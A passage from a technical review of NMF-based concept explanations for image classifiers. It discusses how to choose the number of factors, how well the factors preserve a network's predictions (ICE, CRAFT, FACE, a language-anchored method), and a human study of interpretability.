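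In other sets, an extra factor improved the existing ones. When k rose from three to four for the Statue of Liberty, one factor matched the background, and the IoU of the factor for the statue's base rose from 14% to 40%. For the Taj Mahal, the same change raised the IoU for the main building from 45% to 72%. These factors probably no longer covered the surroundings as well. The IoU for the pyramids hardly changed, at 56%, 55% and 52% for two, three and four factors.

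The motorbikes in PASCAL-Part are harder to fit into a hierarchy, because a factor for people disappears and comes back as the number of factors increases. With three factors, two match the halves of the wheel described earlier and the third matches the headlight. With four, one matches people. Collins and colleagues write that this factor emerges at k = 4, but their list of labels also includes a person factor at k = 2 and none at k = 3. The run with three factors may have ended in a poor local minimum, or people may have been divided between factors, none of which covered enough of them to get the label.

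### Why the maps look nested

Adding a component to PCA leaves the earlier ones unchanged, because each new component describes variation that the others left over. NMF recomputes all its factors for each k, a difference Zhang and colleagues mention when comparing the two methods. Kim, Kodani and colleagues (2026) make the same point about NMF in general in *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment*, so they consider both what the factors mean and how well they fit when choosing k.

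In the first worked example, the rows are (2, 1, 0), (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3). The best single factor is about (1.59, 1.13, 1.00), a mixture of the patterns W₁ = (2, 1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 3). With two factors, NMF returns the two patterns instead of the mixture.

The heat maps still look nested. The single factor has the coefficients 0.90, 1.79, 0.86 and 1.76, which equal 0.90 times the first pattern's map (1, 2, 0, 1) plus 0.86 times the second pattern's map (0, 0, 1, 1). This is no accident. The coefficients of a single factor w are Awᵀ/‖w‖². If a larger factorization HW fits A well, we can put HW in place of A:

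Awᵀ/‖w‖² ≈ Σⱼ (Wⱼwᵀ/‖w‖²) Hⱼ

None of the weights in brackets can be negative, so the map for k = 1 is always close to a sum of the later maps. The step from "whole body" to "midsection and limbs" would therefore look like a split in almost any data, and is weak evidence of how the network organizes bodies.

There is no such guarantee from k = 2 onwards. Suppose an image has three positions, with activations (2, 1, 0, 0) at the head, (0, 1, 1, 0) at the torso and (0, 0, 1, 2) at the legs. With three factors, NMF can fit these rows exactly only by using the rows themselves as the factors. With two, the best factors are about (2, 1.24, 0.18, 0) and (0, 0.18, 1.24, 2).

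| Position | Coefficients with two factors | Coefficients with three factors |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.94, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Torso | 0.24, 0.24 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Legs | 0, 0.94 | 0, 0, 1 |

The torso belonged equally to the earlier upper-body and lower-body factors, so the new torso factor has two parents. The three parts therefore don't form a tree, even though the heat maps would look normal.

### How to test for nesting

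A test starts by matching the factors of successive factorizations by the cosine similarity of their rows of W. Factors with a close match have survived the change of k. For the rest, one can try to build the old maps from the new ones:

H_old ≈ H_new B, with no negative entry in B

This is another non-negative least squares problem. Scaling every column of both H matrices to the same length first makes the entries of B comparable. A large error means that the old maps are not sums of the new ones, but a small error does not prove that the factors form a hierarchy. In the example above, the fit is perfect, and only the two equal entries in the torso's row of B show that there is no hierarchy. In a true hierarchy, each row of B has one large entry, which identifies the new factor's parent. A row with only small entries belongs to a factor for something the smaller factorization left out, as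 the beam probably was.

Repeating the test with several random starts for each k is worthwhile because solutions from unrelated local minima can hide a real hierarchy. Splitting one factor at a time, as CRAFT does, also produces a tree for display, but this method imposes the hierarchy, so the tree is not evidence that the activations have one.

### Reconstruction error

The lowest possible error never rises with k, because an additional factor can always be left at zero. Choosing k by the smallest error would therefore pick the largest k tried, so users look for a bend in the error curve, beyond which more factors help little. Where the bend lies is often a matter of judgement. *Compact representation of temporal processes in echosounder time series via matrix decomposition* (2020), which applied a form of NMF to sonar recordings, also plotted the error for a shuffled copy of the data.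 A factor that lowers the error no more in the real data than in the shuffled copy probably doesn't capture any structure.

Another approach is to measure the error on data that had no part in computing W. Kim and colleagues did this with attendance at a university library, in a matrix of 92 events and 39 categories of visitor. They left out each year's events in turn, computed W from the others, and then fitted only the coefficients of the excluded events. The error fell by 41.9% from two factors to three and by another 13.3% from three to four. (They used a measure of error other than the squared one.)

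This test favours a large k, because the coefficients are fitted to the same events whose error it measures. A stricter test is to hide some entries of the matrix and predict them from the rest. According to *Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2022), a method of this kind recovered the true number of factors in synthetic data more accurately than several common alternatives. With feature maps, one could hold out whole images, fit their coefficients on half of the channels and predict the other half. The images should be held out whole because neighbouring positions in an image are too alike for a fair test.

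All these variants favor factors that capture strong activations over a large area, which is why the sky in the earlier set of car photographs was almost as likely to get a factor as the wheels.

### Overlap with labelled parts

Collins and colleagues also varied the number of factors, k, when they compared layers, and found that the best value was between 3 and 5. They note that the best k depends on the network, the layer, the images and how detailed the labels are, since a larger k may split a leg into ankle and thigh when the labels have only "leg".

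The labels can change the best k even when the network and images stay the same. Suppose three factors match a head, a torso and the legs exactly, for an average IoU of 100%. A fourth factor that splits the legs into two equal halves lowers the average to 75%, because each half has an IoU of 50% with the whole. If the annotator had labelled the halves separately, three factors would average 83% and four would average 100%, so the best k would be 4 instead of 3. The optimum of 3 to 5 therefore depends partly on how Collins and colleagues drew their masks, which makes it a poor default for other images. The criterion also cannot be used without labels.

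### Preserved predictions

For ICE, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing k to meet a required level of fidelity. They measured fidelity for 5 to 50 factors per class. This criterion gives no reason to add a factor for a pattern the classifier doesn't use, even if the pattern is large and strong. For example, if the car classifier ignored the sky, adding a third factor for the sky would lower the reconstruction error without changing the predictions.

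According to *FACE*, factors that reconstruct the activations may seem meaningful but miss what the model relies on, which is a reason to check predictions even when the maps look convincing. But a k chosen for one class's score may be too small to separate things that matter to other classes, or that affect the score equally.

*ConSim* (2025) tested explanations by how well they enabled a language model to predict a classifier's outputs. For each method and dataset, it chose among 3, 5, 10, 20, 50, 150 and 500 concepts on separate validation samples, although some runs of NMF with many concepts did not finish in time. The best number was often very high. The paper's explanation is that the language model saw only the most important concepts, so computing more of them didn't make the explanations longer. Zhang and colleagues also treated the number of factors to compute and the number to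 show as separate choices. In their study with human participants, they computed ten factors per class and used the five with the highest weights.

### Agreement between reruns

The rerun check from the discussion of uniqueness can also compare values of k. A widely used alternative is the cophenetic correlation. Each run groups the rows of A by their strongest factor, and a consensus matrix records the fraction of runs in which each pair of rows falls in the same group. The score measures how closely a tree of clusters built from this matrix reproduces it, and is near 1 when the runs keep producing the same groups.

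There are several reasons to avoid this score for feature maps. The sonar study notes that assigning each observation to one factor conflicts with NMF, which describes observations as mixtures, so it chose k mainly by the error. The rule for reading the score is also vague. *Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* describes choosing the k at which the score drops steeply, while *Rank Suggestion in Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) describes choosing the k at which it first begins to drop. The latter paper adds that this drop can be extremely small and reports that the score behaves erratically at higher k on all its datasets. The size of the consensus matrix is another obstacle, since 19,600 positions produce 384 million entries.

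Matching the rows of W avoids these problems. Kim and colleagues compared the factors from each reduced set of events with those from the full set. The average cosine was 0.9992 for three factors and 0.9727 for four, and they chose three, although four gave a lower error. An average of 0.9727 could mean that three factors stayed the same and the fourth had a cosine of only 0.89. In that case, they could instead have kept k = 4 and marked the fourth factor as unreliable.

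Choosing the number of factors, k, by stability tends to give a small k, because a few dominant patterns are easy to find again. In the library data, two of the three factors were almost pure categories, with 99.6% of one factor's weight on temporary external visitors and 97.8% of another's on undergraduates. A k that gives stable factors can still be too small for the question being studied.

### Human inspection

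*Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* calls expert knowledge the usual basis for choosing k. For heat maps, this means trying several values and keeping the one whose maps make the most sense. No other criterion directly measures whether a person can use the result. But this one favours factors that match what the person expected to see, and a network may distinguish things people have no name for. Having someone name the factors without knowing k reduces this bias, as blind naming also does when comparing layers.

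### Two choices from 2026

*Beyond Heatmaps*, the concept-graph classifier, chooses k automatically by how specific the factors are to a class. For each factor, it takes the 10% of image patches with the highest coefficients and computes Dᵢ, the share that comes from the most common class among them. It then tries every k from 6 to 16 and keeps the one with the highest score:

Score(k) = (1/k) Σᵢ Dᵢ − Pₖ

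The penalty Pₖ is larger when the class-specific factors (those with Dᵢ of at least 0.6) are unevenly divided between the classes. The table shows the chosen values for three networks. The first three datasets contain photographs of skin lesions, and the last contains ImageNet images of ambulances and recreational vehicles.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
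| PH2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Derm7pt | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| ImageNet | 8 | 16 | 10 |

For the same photographs, the best k ranges from 6 to 16 depending on the network. Three of the twelve chosen values lie at an end of the permitted range, so a wider search might have selected values outside it. The score suits a method meant for classification, but it would be a bad guide to the parts of an object, because a wheel factor that responds equally to ambulances and recreational vehicles gets a Dᵢ of about 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes.

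A single image may need far fewer factors than the collection. After the classifier discarded weak matches, ResNet-50 used an average of 2.0 of the 10 factors per PH2 image, 3.8 of 9 for HAM10000 and 6.4 of 8 for ImageNet.

Mahner and colleagues instead compared all their vision models at k = 50. They also tried values from 10 to 200 and report that their main results do not depend on this choice. A common k suits their purpose because they pair every factor of one model with exactly one factor of another, but it also means that a model with 20 clear patterns and one with 200 must both be described by 50 factors. Even if the overall results are robust, a particular factor found at one k may not appear at another.

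### Signs of too few factors

A map that joins unrelated regions can be a sign that the number of factors, k, is too small. With two factors for the Statue of Liberty, one matched both the base and the torch and head at the top. With three, the base had its own factor. Before raising k, one can average the activations over each region and compute the cosine similarity of the averages. If it is almost 1, the layer barely distinguishes the regions, and more factors are unlikely to separate them. If it is clearly lower, a single factor combines two patterns.

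The residual can also indicate whether to add a factor. Plotting the squared residual at each position on the grid gives a map of what the factors leave out. If the values are large on the same kind of object in many images, that object probably needs its own factor. Scattered residuals without a common subject are a weaker reason to add one.

### Signs of too many factors

Duplicate factors have similar rows of W and similar heat maps. To test a suspected pair, one can delete one factor, recompute the coefficients with the other factors fixed, and see whether the error rises noticeably. Factors can share labels without being duplicates. With four factors for cats, three matched the eyes and nose among other parts, but these are so small that any blob over the face covers them.

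Fragments are pieces of something that a single factor covered at a smaller k, such as the top and bottom of the motorbike wheel. The activations for the two pieces may differ, because the top of a wheel is near the mudguard and the bottom touches the road. A division that recurs in other runs and in new photographs reflects such a difference, even if the labels don't include it. If the division changes from run to run, it is more likely a result of having more factors than needed.

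A factor can also be confined to one image. If sᵢ is the sum of its coefficients in image i, then

N = (Σᵢ sᵢ)² / Σᵢ sᵢ²

is roughly the number of images it describes. A factor spread equally over 40 images has N = 40, and one with 95% of its total in a single image has N of about 1.1. Such a factor may describe a real but rare object, an unusually bright photograph or a watermark. It can't show what several images have in common, so its name should refer to that one image until further examples turn up.

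These signs often appear together, because one object may need another factor while another object already has too many. In the motorbike images, the wheel had two factors and people had none at the same k. When this happens, no single k suits the whole set, so it is better to report the factors at two or three neighbouring values of k and rely mainly on those that appear at all of them.

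## How much of the network's output survives when the factors replace its activations?

Researchers can test a factorization by feeding HW to the network's remaining layers in place of A. Zhang and colleagues built ICE around this step, and "invertible" in its name refers to mapping coefficients back to activations. The mapping only approximates A, because the factorization drops the residual, but it lets researchers measure the loss. ACE, the earlier clustering method, could not reconstruct the activations because it discarded many image segments and reduced the rest to cluster memberships.

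### From coefficients to a class score

When only averaging and a linear classifier follow the factorized layer, each factor contributes a fixed amount per unit of its average coefficient to a class's score, as explained earlier. The residual contributes too. Let h̄ hold an image's k average coefficients, r̄ its average residual in each channel, v the class's weights for the channels and b a constant. Averaging A = HW + R over the grid, where R is the residual, then multiplying by v and adding b gives

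score = h̄Wv + r̄v + b

The first term is the sum of the factors' contributions. The second is what the score loses when HW replaces A.

Errors at different positions can cancel in r̄. In the first worked example, one factor leaves a squared error of 14.30, more than a quarter of the sum of the squared activations, but the score for the class with weights (1, 0.5, −1) changes only from 1.25 to 1.53 because HW is too high at some positions and too low at others.

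Conversely, a small residual can change the predicted class. Suppose an image has the average activations (6, 3, 0.5), and HW gives (6, 3, 0). The residual makes up about half a per cent of the squared length. Class 1 has the weights (1, 1, 0), class 2 has (1, 0.9, 1), and both constants are zero. The original scores are 9 and 9.2, so the network chooses class 2. With HW, the scores are 9 and 8.7, so it chooses class 1.

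The choice between two classes depends on the difference between their weights, v₁ − v₂, so dropping the residual shifts the gap between their scores by r̄(v₁ − v₂). For a residual of a given size, the shift is largest when r̄ points along that difference. NMF does not specifically reduce the error in this direction, because the squared error it minimizes weights all channels equally.

*FACE* goes further and claims that a low squared error offers no control over the predictions, since large output weights can amplify any residual. Akash and colleagues point out that a small error does limit the change in the scores. Both are partly right. For a given network, a score can change by at most the length of r̄ times the length of v, but this limit can be far larger than the gap between the two highest class scores, so the predicted class can still change.

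The formula is exact only for a linear output. For earlier layers, ICE estimates a factor's effect by computing the score twice, once with a tiny amount of the factor added to the original activations and once with the same amount subtracted from them. It divides the difference between the scores by the size of the change and averages the result over many positions.

### What ICE preserved

Zhang and colleagues tested their class-by-class factorizations on two ResNet-50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for the CUB birds, with 5 to 50 factors per class. The test images had played no part in computing the factors. The researchers used two measures:

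- Label agreement is the share of images for which HW and A lead to the same class.
- Relative score error is the total absolute change in the true class's score, divided by the total absolute original score.

PCA did best on both. NMF was close but fell further behind as k grew, and k-means did worst. The three methods rank in the same order on reconstruction error. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless credit NMF with superior fidelity, but this is true only in comparison with k-means. In their conclusion, they acknowledge PCA's lead and prefer NMF because participants in their human study could make more sense of its factors.

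The test of label agreement was easier than it sounds, because it considered only the top five classes for each image. It would not detect a case where HW raised the sixth-ranked class above all the others. Random guessing would also succeed 20% of the time instead of 0.1%.

Some restriction of this kind is hard to avoid when every class has its own W, because a class's factors can make other things look like that class. Suppose the only factor for dogs is (2, 1, 0), and the dog class has weights (1, 0.5, −1). A cat with activations (1, 1, 3) has a dog score of −1.5. The best approximation of the cat with the dog factor is (1.2, 0.6, 0), which has a dog score of +1.5. The score rises because the factor is zero in the third channel, which held the evidence against a dog.

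Zhang and colleagues also tried using the approximation itself as the classifier. With 30 or more factors, accuracy fell by 2–5% for NMF and PCA. They suggest accepting this loss where accurate explanations are important, because the factors then describe the deployed model completely. However, the five candidates probably come from the original network's ranking, in which case its final layers still have to run.

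Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, reimplemented ICE for groups of 4 to 14 bird species with 5 to 30 factors. Label agreement averaged 88.93%. It dropped sharply at five factors, to 20% or less in the worst cases, and dropped more steeply with more species. Agreement hardly improved beyond 15 factors. All the species in a group apparently shared one factorization, and five factors are few for telling 14 species apart. Mutahar and Miller then replaced the linear output with a decision tree trained on the average coefficients, which lowered average agreement to 78.71%.

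Training a new output layer can hide what the factors leave out. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) computed 3,000 NMF factors for a ResNet-50 and trained a new linear classifier on the similarity between each factor and an image's activations. It classified 79.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the original network. A version that used about 21 factors per image reached 79.0%.

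These are good results for a classifier that people can inspect, but they don't show that the network's own output layer would give the same answers. ResNet-50's last layer also has only 2,048 channels, so 3,000 directions could preserve nearly all the information in it even if they were meaningless. The test on birds was stricter because it used 200 factors for a ResNet-18, whose last layer has 512 channels. Accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 76.7% for the original.

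### Adding the predictions to the objective

In October 2025, *FACE* proposed choosing the factors partly by their effect on the output. Its objective is

½‖A − HW‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

where p and q are the class probabilities that the network computes from A and from HW. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q), is the sum over all classes of p log(p/q). It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the network gives two classes 90% and 10%, and the approximation gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23. The user sets λ, the weight of this penalty.

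Multiplicative updates don't work for this objective, because the second term depends on the network's output layer. The program instead takes small gradient steps, sets any negative entries of H and W to zero after each step, and leaves the network unchanged. Like CRAFT, it averages each channel over crops of the images.

The main comparison used 25 factors per class and only images that the network classified correctly. The images came from ten ImageNet classes, five classes of COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and four face attributes in CelebA. The table shows the divergence for ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network.

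| Images and network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE had the lowest divergence throughout, although ICE had the lowest squared error in all six cases. So the factors that best reproduce the activations don't always best reproduce the output. In one case, ResNet-34 recognized only 40% of the trains from CRAFT's approximation, but all of them from FACE's.

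The other measures concern single factors. In the deletion test, the program ranks the factors by their estimated influence on the prediction, sets their coefficients to zero one after another, starting with the most influential, and records the accuracy each time. If a₀ is the accuracy before any deletion and aⱼ the accuracy after j deletions, the score is

deletion score = (1/(k + 1)) Σⱼ (a₀ − aⱼ)

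The insertion test starts with no factors, adds them in the same order and measures how quickly accuracy recovers. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, the deletion scores were 0.484 for ICE, 0.752 for CRAFT and 0.891 for FACE. The insertion scores were closer together, at 0.908 for ICE, 0.932 for CRAFT and 0.969 for FACE.

With 25 factors, the deletion score would be 0.891 if all the accuracy vanished at about the third deletion. Factorizations therefore score higher when they pack the evidence for a class into very few factors. If a network relied equally on ten parts of an animal and stayed accurate without four of them, a factorization that separated the parts perfectly would score about 0.81, while one that put the whole animal into a single factor could score 0.96.

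### Is the penalty responsible?

An appendix to *FACE* raises doubts about what produced the improvement. It reports the divergence for ResNet-34 on ImageNet at different values of λ.

| λ | 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.466 | 1.744 |

A penalty weight λ of 10⁻²⁵ practically switches the penalty off. The divergence is the same at 10⁻⁵, the value chosen for ImageNet and COCO, so the penalty had no visible effect on the divergence at that setting. Larger weights increased the divergence. At the true minimum of the objective, raising λ can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, so the optimization failed to find the minimum for large λ. *FACE* similarly explains that the optimization has difficulty matching probabilities across 1,000 classes.

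The starting values had a much larger effect. For the class "golf", an SVD-based start gave a divergence of 0.09 and a deletion score of 0.92, while a random start gave 1.49 and 0.39. This difference in deletion score is larger than the one between FACE and ICE.

The squared errors also suggest that the comparison with CRAFT was uneven. FACE had a lower squared error than CRAFT in four of the six cases. CRAFT uses plain NMF, which minimizes only this error, so at its minimum it can't do worse than FACE on the same matrix. Either the matrices differed or the CRAFT runs stopped before reaching that minimum.

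For CelebA, *FACE* used a λ of 10⁵ and obtained a divergence of about 0.02, so the penalty may well have helped. For ImageNet and COCO, the results show that *FACE*'s factors preserve the predictions better, but not that the penalty is the reason. Running the same program from the same start with λ = 0 would show whether it is.

Preserving the chosen class is also a much weaker result than preserving the probabilities. At λ = 10⁻⁵, HW led to the correct class for all the ImageNet images, but the absolute differences between the original and new probabilities summed to 0.532 on average, which means that about 27 percentage points of probability moved from some classes to others.

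### Fixing the coefficients in advance

In July 2026, Akash and colleagues published a language-anchored decomposition that is also meant to find factors that matter to the prediction, but its objective does not include the network's output. The method fixes H in advance and computes only W.

A language model first proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "maple neck" for electric guitars. The program then draws a small red circle around one grid position at a time. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match, compares each marked image with each phrase. These scores form H, with one row per position and one column per phrase. The program then finds the non-negative W that minimizes ½‖A − HW‖², which is a convex problem because H is fixed. To score a new image, the method keeps W fixed, as ICE does, and doesn't use CLIP.

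Akash and colleagues compared the methods on 500 ImageNet classes, using ResNet-34 and 25 factors per class. They also ran ordinary NMF, with H learned from the data, on the same activations.

| Method | Same class from HW as from A | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored | 100.0% | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Ordinary NMF, same activations | 100.0% | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE | 99.8% | 0.952 | 0.939 |
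| CRAFT | 97.6% | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 99.7% | 0.907 | 0.545 |

The new method and ordinary NMF thus both preserved the predictions, though neither has a penalty for changing them. On 364 classes of Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the new method again had the highest insertion score and FACE the highest deletion score. On MobileNetV3-Large, FACE preserved only 85.6% of the predictions, while the new method preserved 99.9%. The two papers share an author, so this is not a fully independent test of FACE.

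Akash and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that language steers the factorization towards directions that are meaningful to the classifier. Another possible explanation is that a small circle may barely change CLIP's score for the whole picture, so each phrase's score would be nearly constant across the grid. The columns of H would then be almost proportional to one another, and a few factors could account for most of the class's average activations. Deleting those factors would destroy the prediction, whatever phrases they belonged to.

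Raising the number of phrases from 25 to 100 lowered the reconstruction error only from 1.483 to 1.382, which fits this explanation. Shuffling each phrase's scores among the positions before computing W would be a good test. If the deletion score stayed high, the match between phrases and positions could not be the cause.

### Are these the network's own units?

The first two rows of the table also show that a matching output reveals little about individual factors. Both factorizations gave the same class as A for almost every image, but deleting their top factors had very different effects.

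This is expected, because the remaining layers receive only the product HW. Any two factorizations with the same product give exactly the same output, at any layer and for every class. The matrix from the discussion of uniqueness has three factorizations with zero error. For a class with weights (1, 0.5, −1) and no constant, these factorizations split the score as follows.

| Factors | Contribution of factor 1 | Contribution of factor 2 | Score |
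|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3) | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| (5/3, 2/3, 0) and (1, 1, 3) | 2 | −1.25 | 0.75 |
| (5/3, 2/3, 0) and (0, 1/2, 5/2) | 3 | −2.25 | 0.75 |

All three versions have perfect fidelity. Deleting the second factor raises the score to 1.5 in the first version and to 3 in the last, so the deletion test does not identify the network's own units either. It shows that a factor matters within its factorization, which is true of both factors in every version.

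In *FACE*'s example of a ResNet-34 that recognizes rabbits, CRAFT's most important factor highlights the head and FACE's highlights the fur. The paper treats the fur as closer to the model's true reasoning because FACE's factors preserve the predictions better. But a better match only favours one product HW over another, and the same product might also split into a head factor and a body factor. Testing whether this network relies on fur would require changing the fur in the photographs.

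High fidelity can also be misleading when the test is too easy. FACE's comparison used only correctly classified images, one class at a time. The simplest approximation replaces every image's activations with the class average, which is k-means with one centre. This average contains no parts, but the network would probably still predict the correct class for most of these images. Reporting the average's fidelity alongside that of the factors would show how much the factors add.

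Replacing the activations with zeros gives another useful comparison. When Akash and colleagues applied their method to a vision transformer, replacing the activations with HW preserved the original class for 98% of the images, but the deletion score was only 0.02. This transformer classifies images from a separate unit that gathers information from all the patches, and the test left that unit unchanged. The prediction therefore survived even after most of the factors were removed, so we can learn almost nothing about the factors from the 98%.

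Low fidelity is easier to interpret than high fidelity. If the predictions change when HW replaces A, the factors leave out something that the later layers use, or they add something that was not in A. High fidelity shows that the factors together are enough to reproduce the output for the images tested, but it gives no reason to prefer them to other factors with the same product, which would give the same output.

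## Do people understand these factors better than those of other methods?

Two factorizations with the same product HW give the later layers the same input, but people may find one of them much easier to understand. Zhang and colleagues used human participants to compare NMF, k-means and PCA. People recognized NMF factors more reliably than PCA components in all three settings, but NMF was clearly better than k-means in only one.

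### How the ICE study worked

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 157 people completed the survey. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of three networks and three methods, so each person saw the factors of only one method. The networks were a ResNet-50 and an Inception-V3 (another convolutional classifier) trained on ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 trained on the CUB bird photographs.

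For each class, the researchers computed ten factors and kept the five with the highest weights in the class's score. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and, beside it, five rows of example images, one for each factor. They had to choose the row that matched the highlighted region. They also described each of the five factors in one or two words.

All five rows came from the same class, so participants had to tell the factor for a dog's ears, say, from the factor for its muzzle, not just recognize a dog. Each person practised on five images and then took the test on 15 more, all from different classes. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Afterwards, participants rated the explanations on a standard satisfaction scale.

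The table shows the average accuracy and the p-values for the differences, which Zhang and colleagues corrected for making several comparisons.

| Setting | NMF | K-means | PCA | NMF vs PCA | NMF vs k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.159 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.019 |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% | p < 0.001 | p = 1.00 |

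NMF's advantage over PCA is large and consistent. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that NMF's factors are "at least equally interpretable" to those of k-means, but the data don't establish this. A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equal, and with about 17 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. They also report that k-means beats PCA with p < 0.001, which is true for the two ResNet-50 networks but not for Inception-V3, where p = 0.754.

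### Names, confidence and satisfaction

Zhang and colleagues measured whether participants agreed on a factor's name by converting the descriptions into word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. They averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of participants. NMF scored 0.59, 0.57 and 0.70 in the three settings, k-means 0.56, 0.53 and 0.70, and PCA 0.52, 0.49 and 0.59. The scores differed significantly only for the bird photographs, where both NMF and k-means scored higher than PCA.

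These scores are hard to interpret on their own. "Ear" and "nose" occur in similar contexts, so two people who named different parts could still seem to agree somewhat. If everyone wrote "bird" for every factor, agreement would be perfect, but the names would not distinguish the factors. Comparing descriptions of the same factor with descriptions of different factors from the same class would show how much of the agreement is specific to the factor.

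Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, people who saw PCA components reported 78.3% confidence but were right only 37.8% of the time. With NMF, confidence was almost the same, at 77.7%, but accuracy was nearly twice as high. Confidence differed significantly only on the birds, where it was 79.5% for NMF and 61.1% for PCA.

The satisfaction ratings mostly did not differ either. The only significant difference between two methods was on the birds, where people were more satisfied with k-means than with PCA. With Inception-V3, NMF had the highest accuracy but the lowest average rating for how well people felt they understood the explanations. That difference in ratings may be due to chance, but it supports testing understanding with a task instead of asking people whether an explanation makes sense.

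### How far the results generalize

Zhang and colleagues took each test photograph from the 10% of images in which the chosen factor was strongest, to avoid asking about a factor that was absent, such as a dog's tail in a photograph of its head. But someone who uses ICE to explain an arbitrary photograph will also see factors with moderate coefficients, and the study does not show how well people recognize those.

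The number of factors was always ten. K-means may need more centres than NMF needs factors, because it can use several centres for one pattern at different strengths. In the first worked example, the positions (2, 1, 0) and (4, 2, 0) could get separate centres, while NMF describes both with one factor. If two such centres were among the five choices, the task would be harder because their example images would look alike. Low accuracy can therefore mean that the factors were too similar, even if each one was easy to understand. Repeating the study with different values of k would show whether NMF's advantage depends on the number of factors.

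The display may also have put PCA at a disadvantage by showing only images with strongly positive coefficients for each component. Images with strongly negative coefficients can be just as informative. Showing both might have helped, although it would also have given participants more to interpret.

The k-means condition stood in for ACE, the older method. Zhang and colleagues clustered the activations at single positions instead of those of image segments, as ACE does, assuming that both would produce similar concepts. This makes the comparison with NMF cleaner, because only the factorization changes, but it does not show how well people would understand ACE's segments.

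Another limit is the small number of classes. Each group answered questions about 15 test images, so one unusually easy or difficult factor could change a method's average by up to 6.7 percentage points. The p-values account for differences between people, but the factors and test images also differed between methods. Two factors could explain NMF's lead of 8.1 points over k-means on the first network, but its lead of 36.6 points over PCA is much too large to explain this way.

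Finally, the researchers excluded anyone whose accuracy was below 20%. This removes some people who were not paying attention, but also some who were trying and could not make sense of the factors. Someone who guessed on all 15 images would have about a 40% chance of being excluded. If more people were guessing in the PCA groups, the rule probably raised PCA's average and made NMF's advantage look smaller than it was.

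### Reconstruction, sparsity and stability

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared the same three methods without human participants. They call this family of factorizations dictionary learning, and the reconstruction errors for ResNet-50 given earlier come from this comparison. Their tests used the penultimate layers of three convolutional networks, with 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. (These were probably crops, since ImageNet's training set has at most 1,300 photographs per class.)

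Each cell in the table gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Lower is better in every row except the second.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.60, 0.54, 0.73 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.75 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.68, 0.44, 0.64 |
| Change between subsets of the images | 0.41, 0.38, 0.43 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.14, 0.16 |
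| Difference between the distributions of A and HW | 0.47, 0.17, 0.24 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.21, 0.24 |
| Distance from HW to the nearest real activations | 2.44, 0.36, 0.16 | 1.76, 0.29, 0.15 | 1.98, 0.29, 0.15 |

The second measure must be the share of coefficients that are zero, although the paper describes it as the share that are not. K-means uses one centre per row, so 95% zeros implies 20 centres. If NMF also had 20 factors, an average row used about six for EfficientNetV2, eleven for ResNet-50 and seven for MobileNetV2. That is a lot for a person to combine, which helps explain why tools such as ICE display only the most influential factors.

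The third measure comes from the test on subsets of 1,000 images mentioned in the discussion of uniqueness. K-means changed least and PCA changed most. The score is probably one minus the average cosine between matched directions, which would make that average about 0.85 for NMF.

NMF may lead PCA on this measure partly because the measure uses cosine similarity, which is never negative for two non-negative vectors but can be for PCA components. PCA can also return the same component with its sign reversed, which would count as a drastic change unless the comparison ignored signs.

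Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF strikes the best balance. It is the outright best in only one of the table's 15 comparisons, but it is never the outright worst, so "compromise" is a fair description. PCA is a better choice when reconstruction matters most, and k-means is better for getting simple, repeatable groups.

They also give a reason to distrust PCA that is unrelated to cancellation. PCA captures variation between rows, so if a dog's head contributes equally to every row, subtracting the mean removes it and no component will represent it. This is a serious problem when each row describes a whole image of a dog. It matters less for ICE, where each row is one position and the head is present at only some positions.

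### What sparse autoencoders gain

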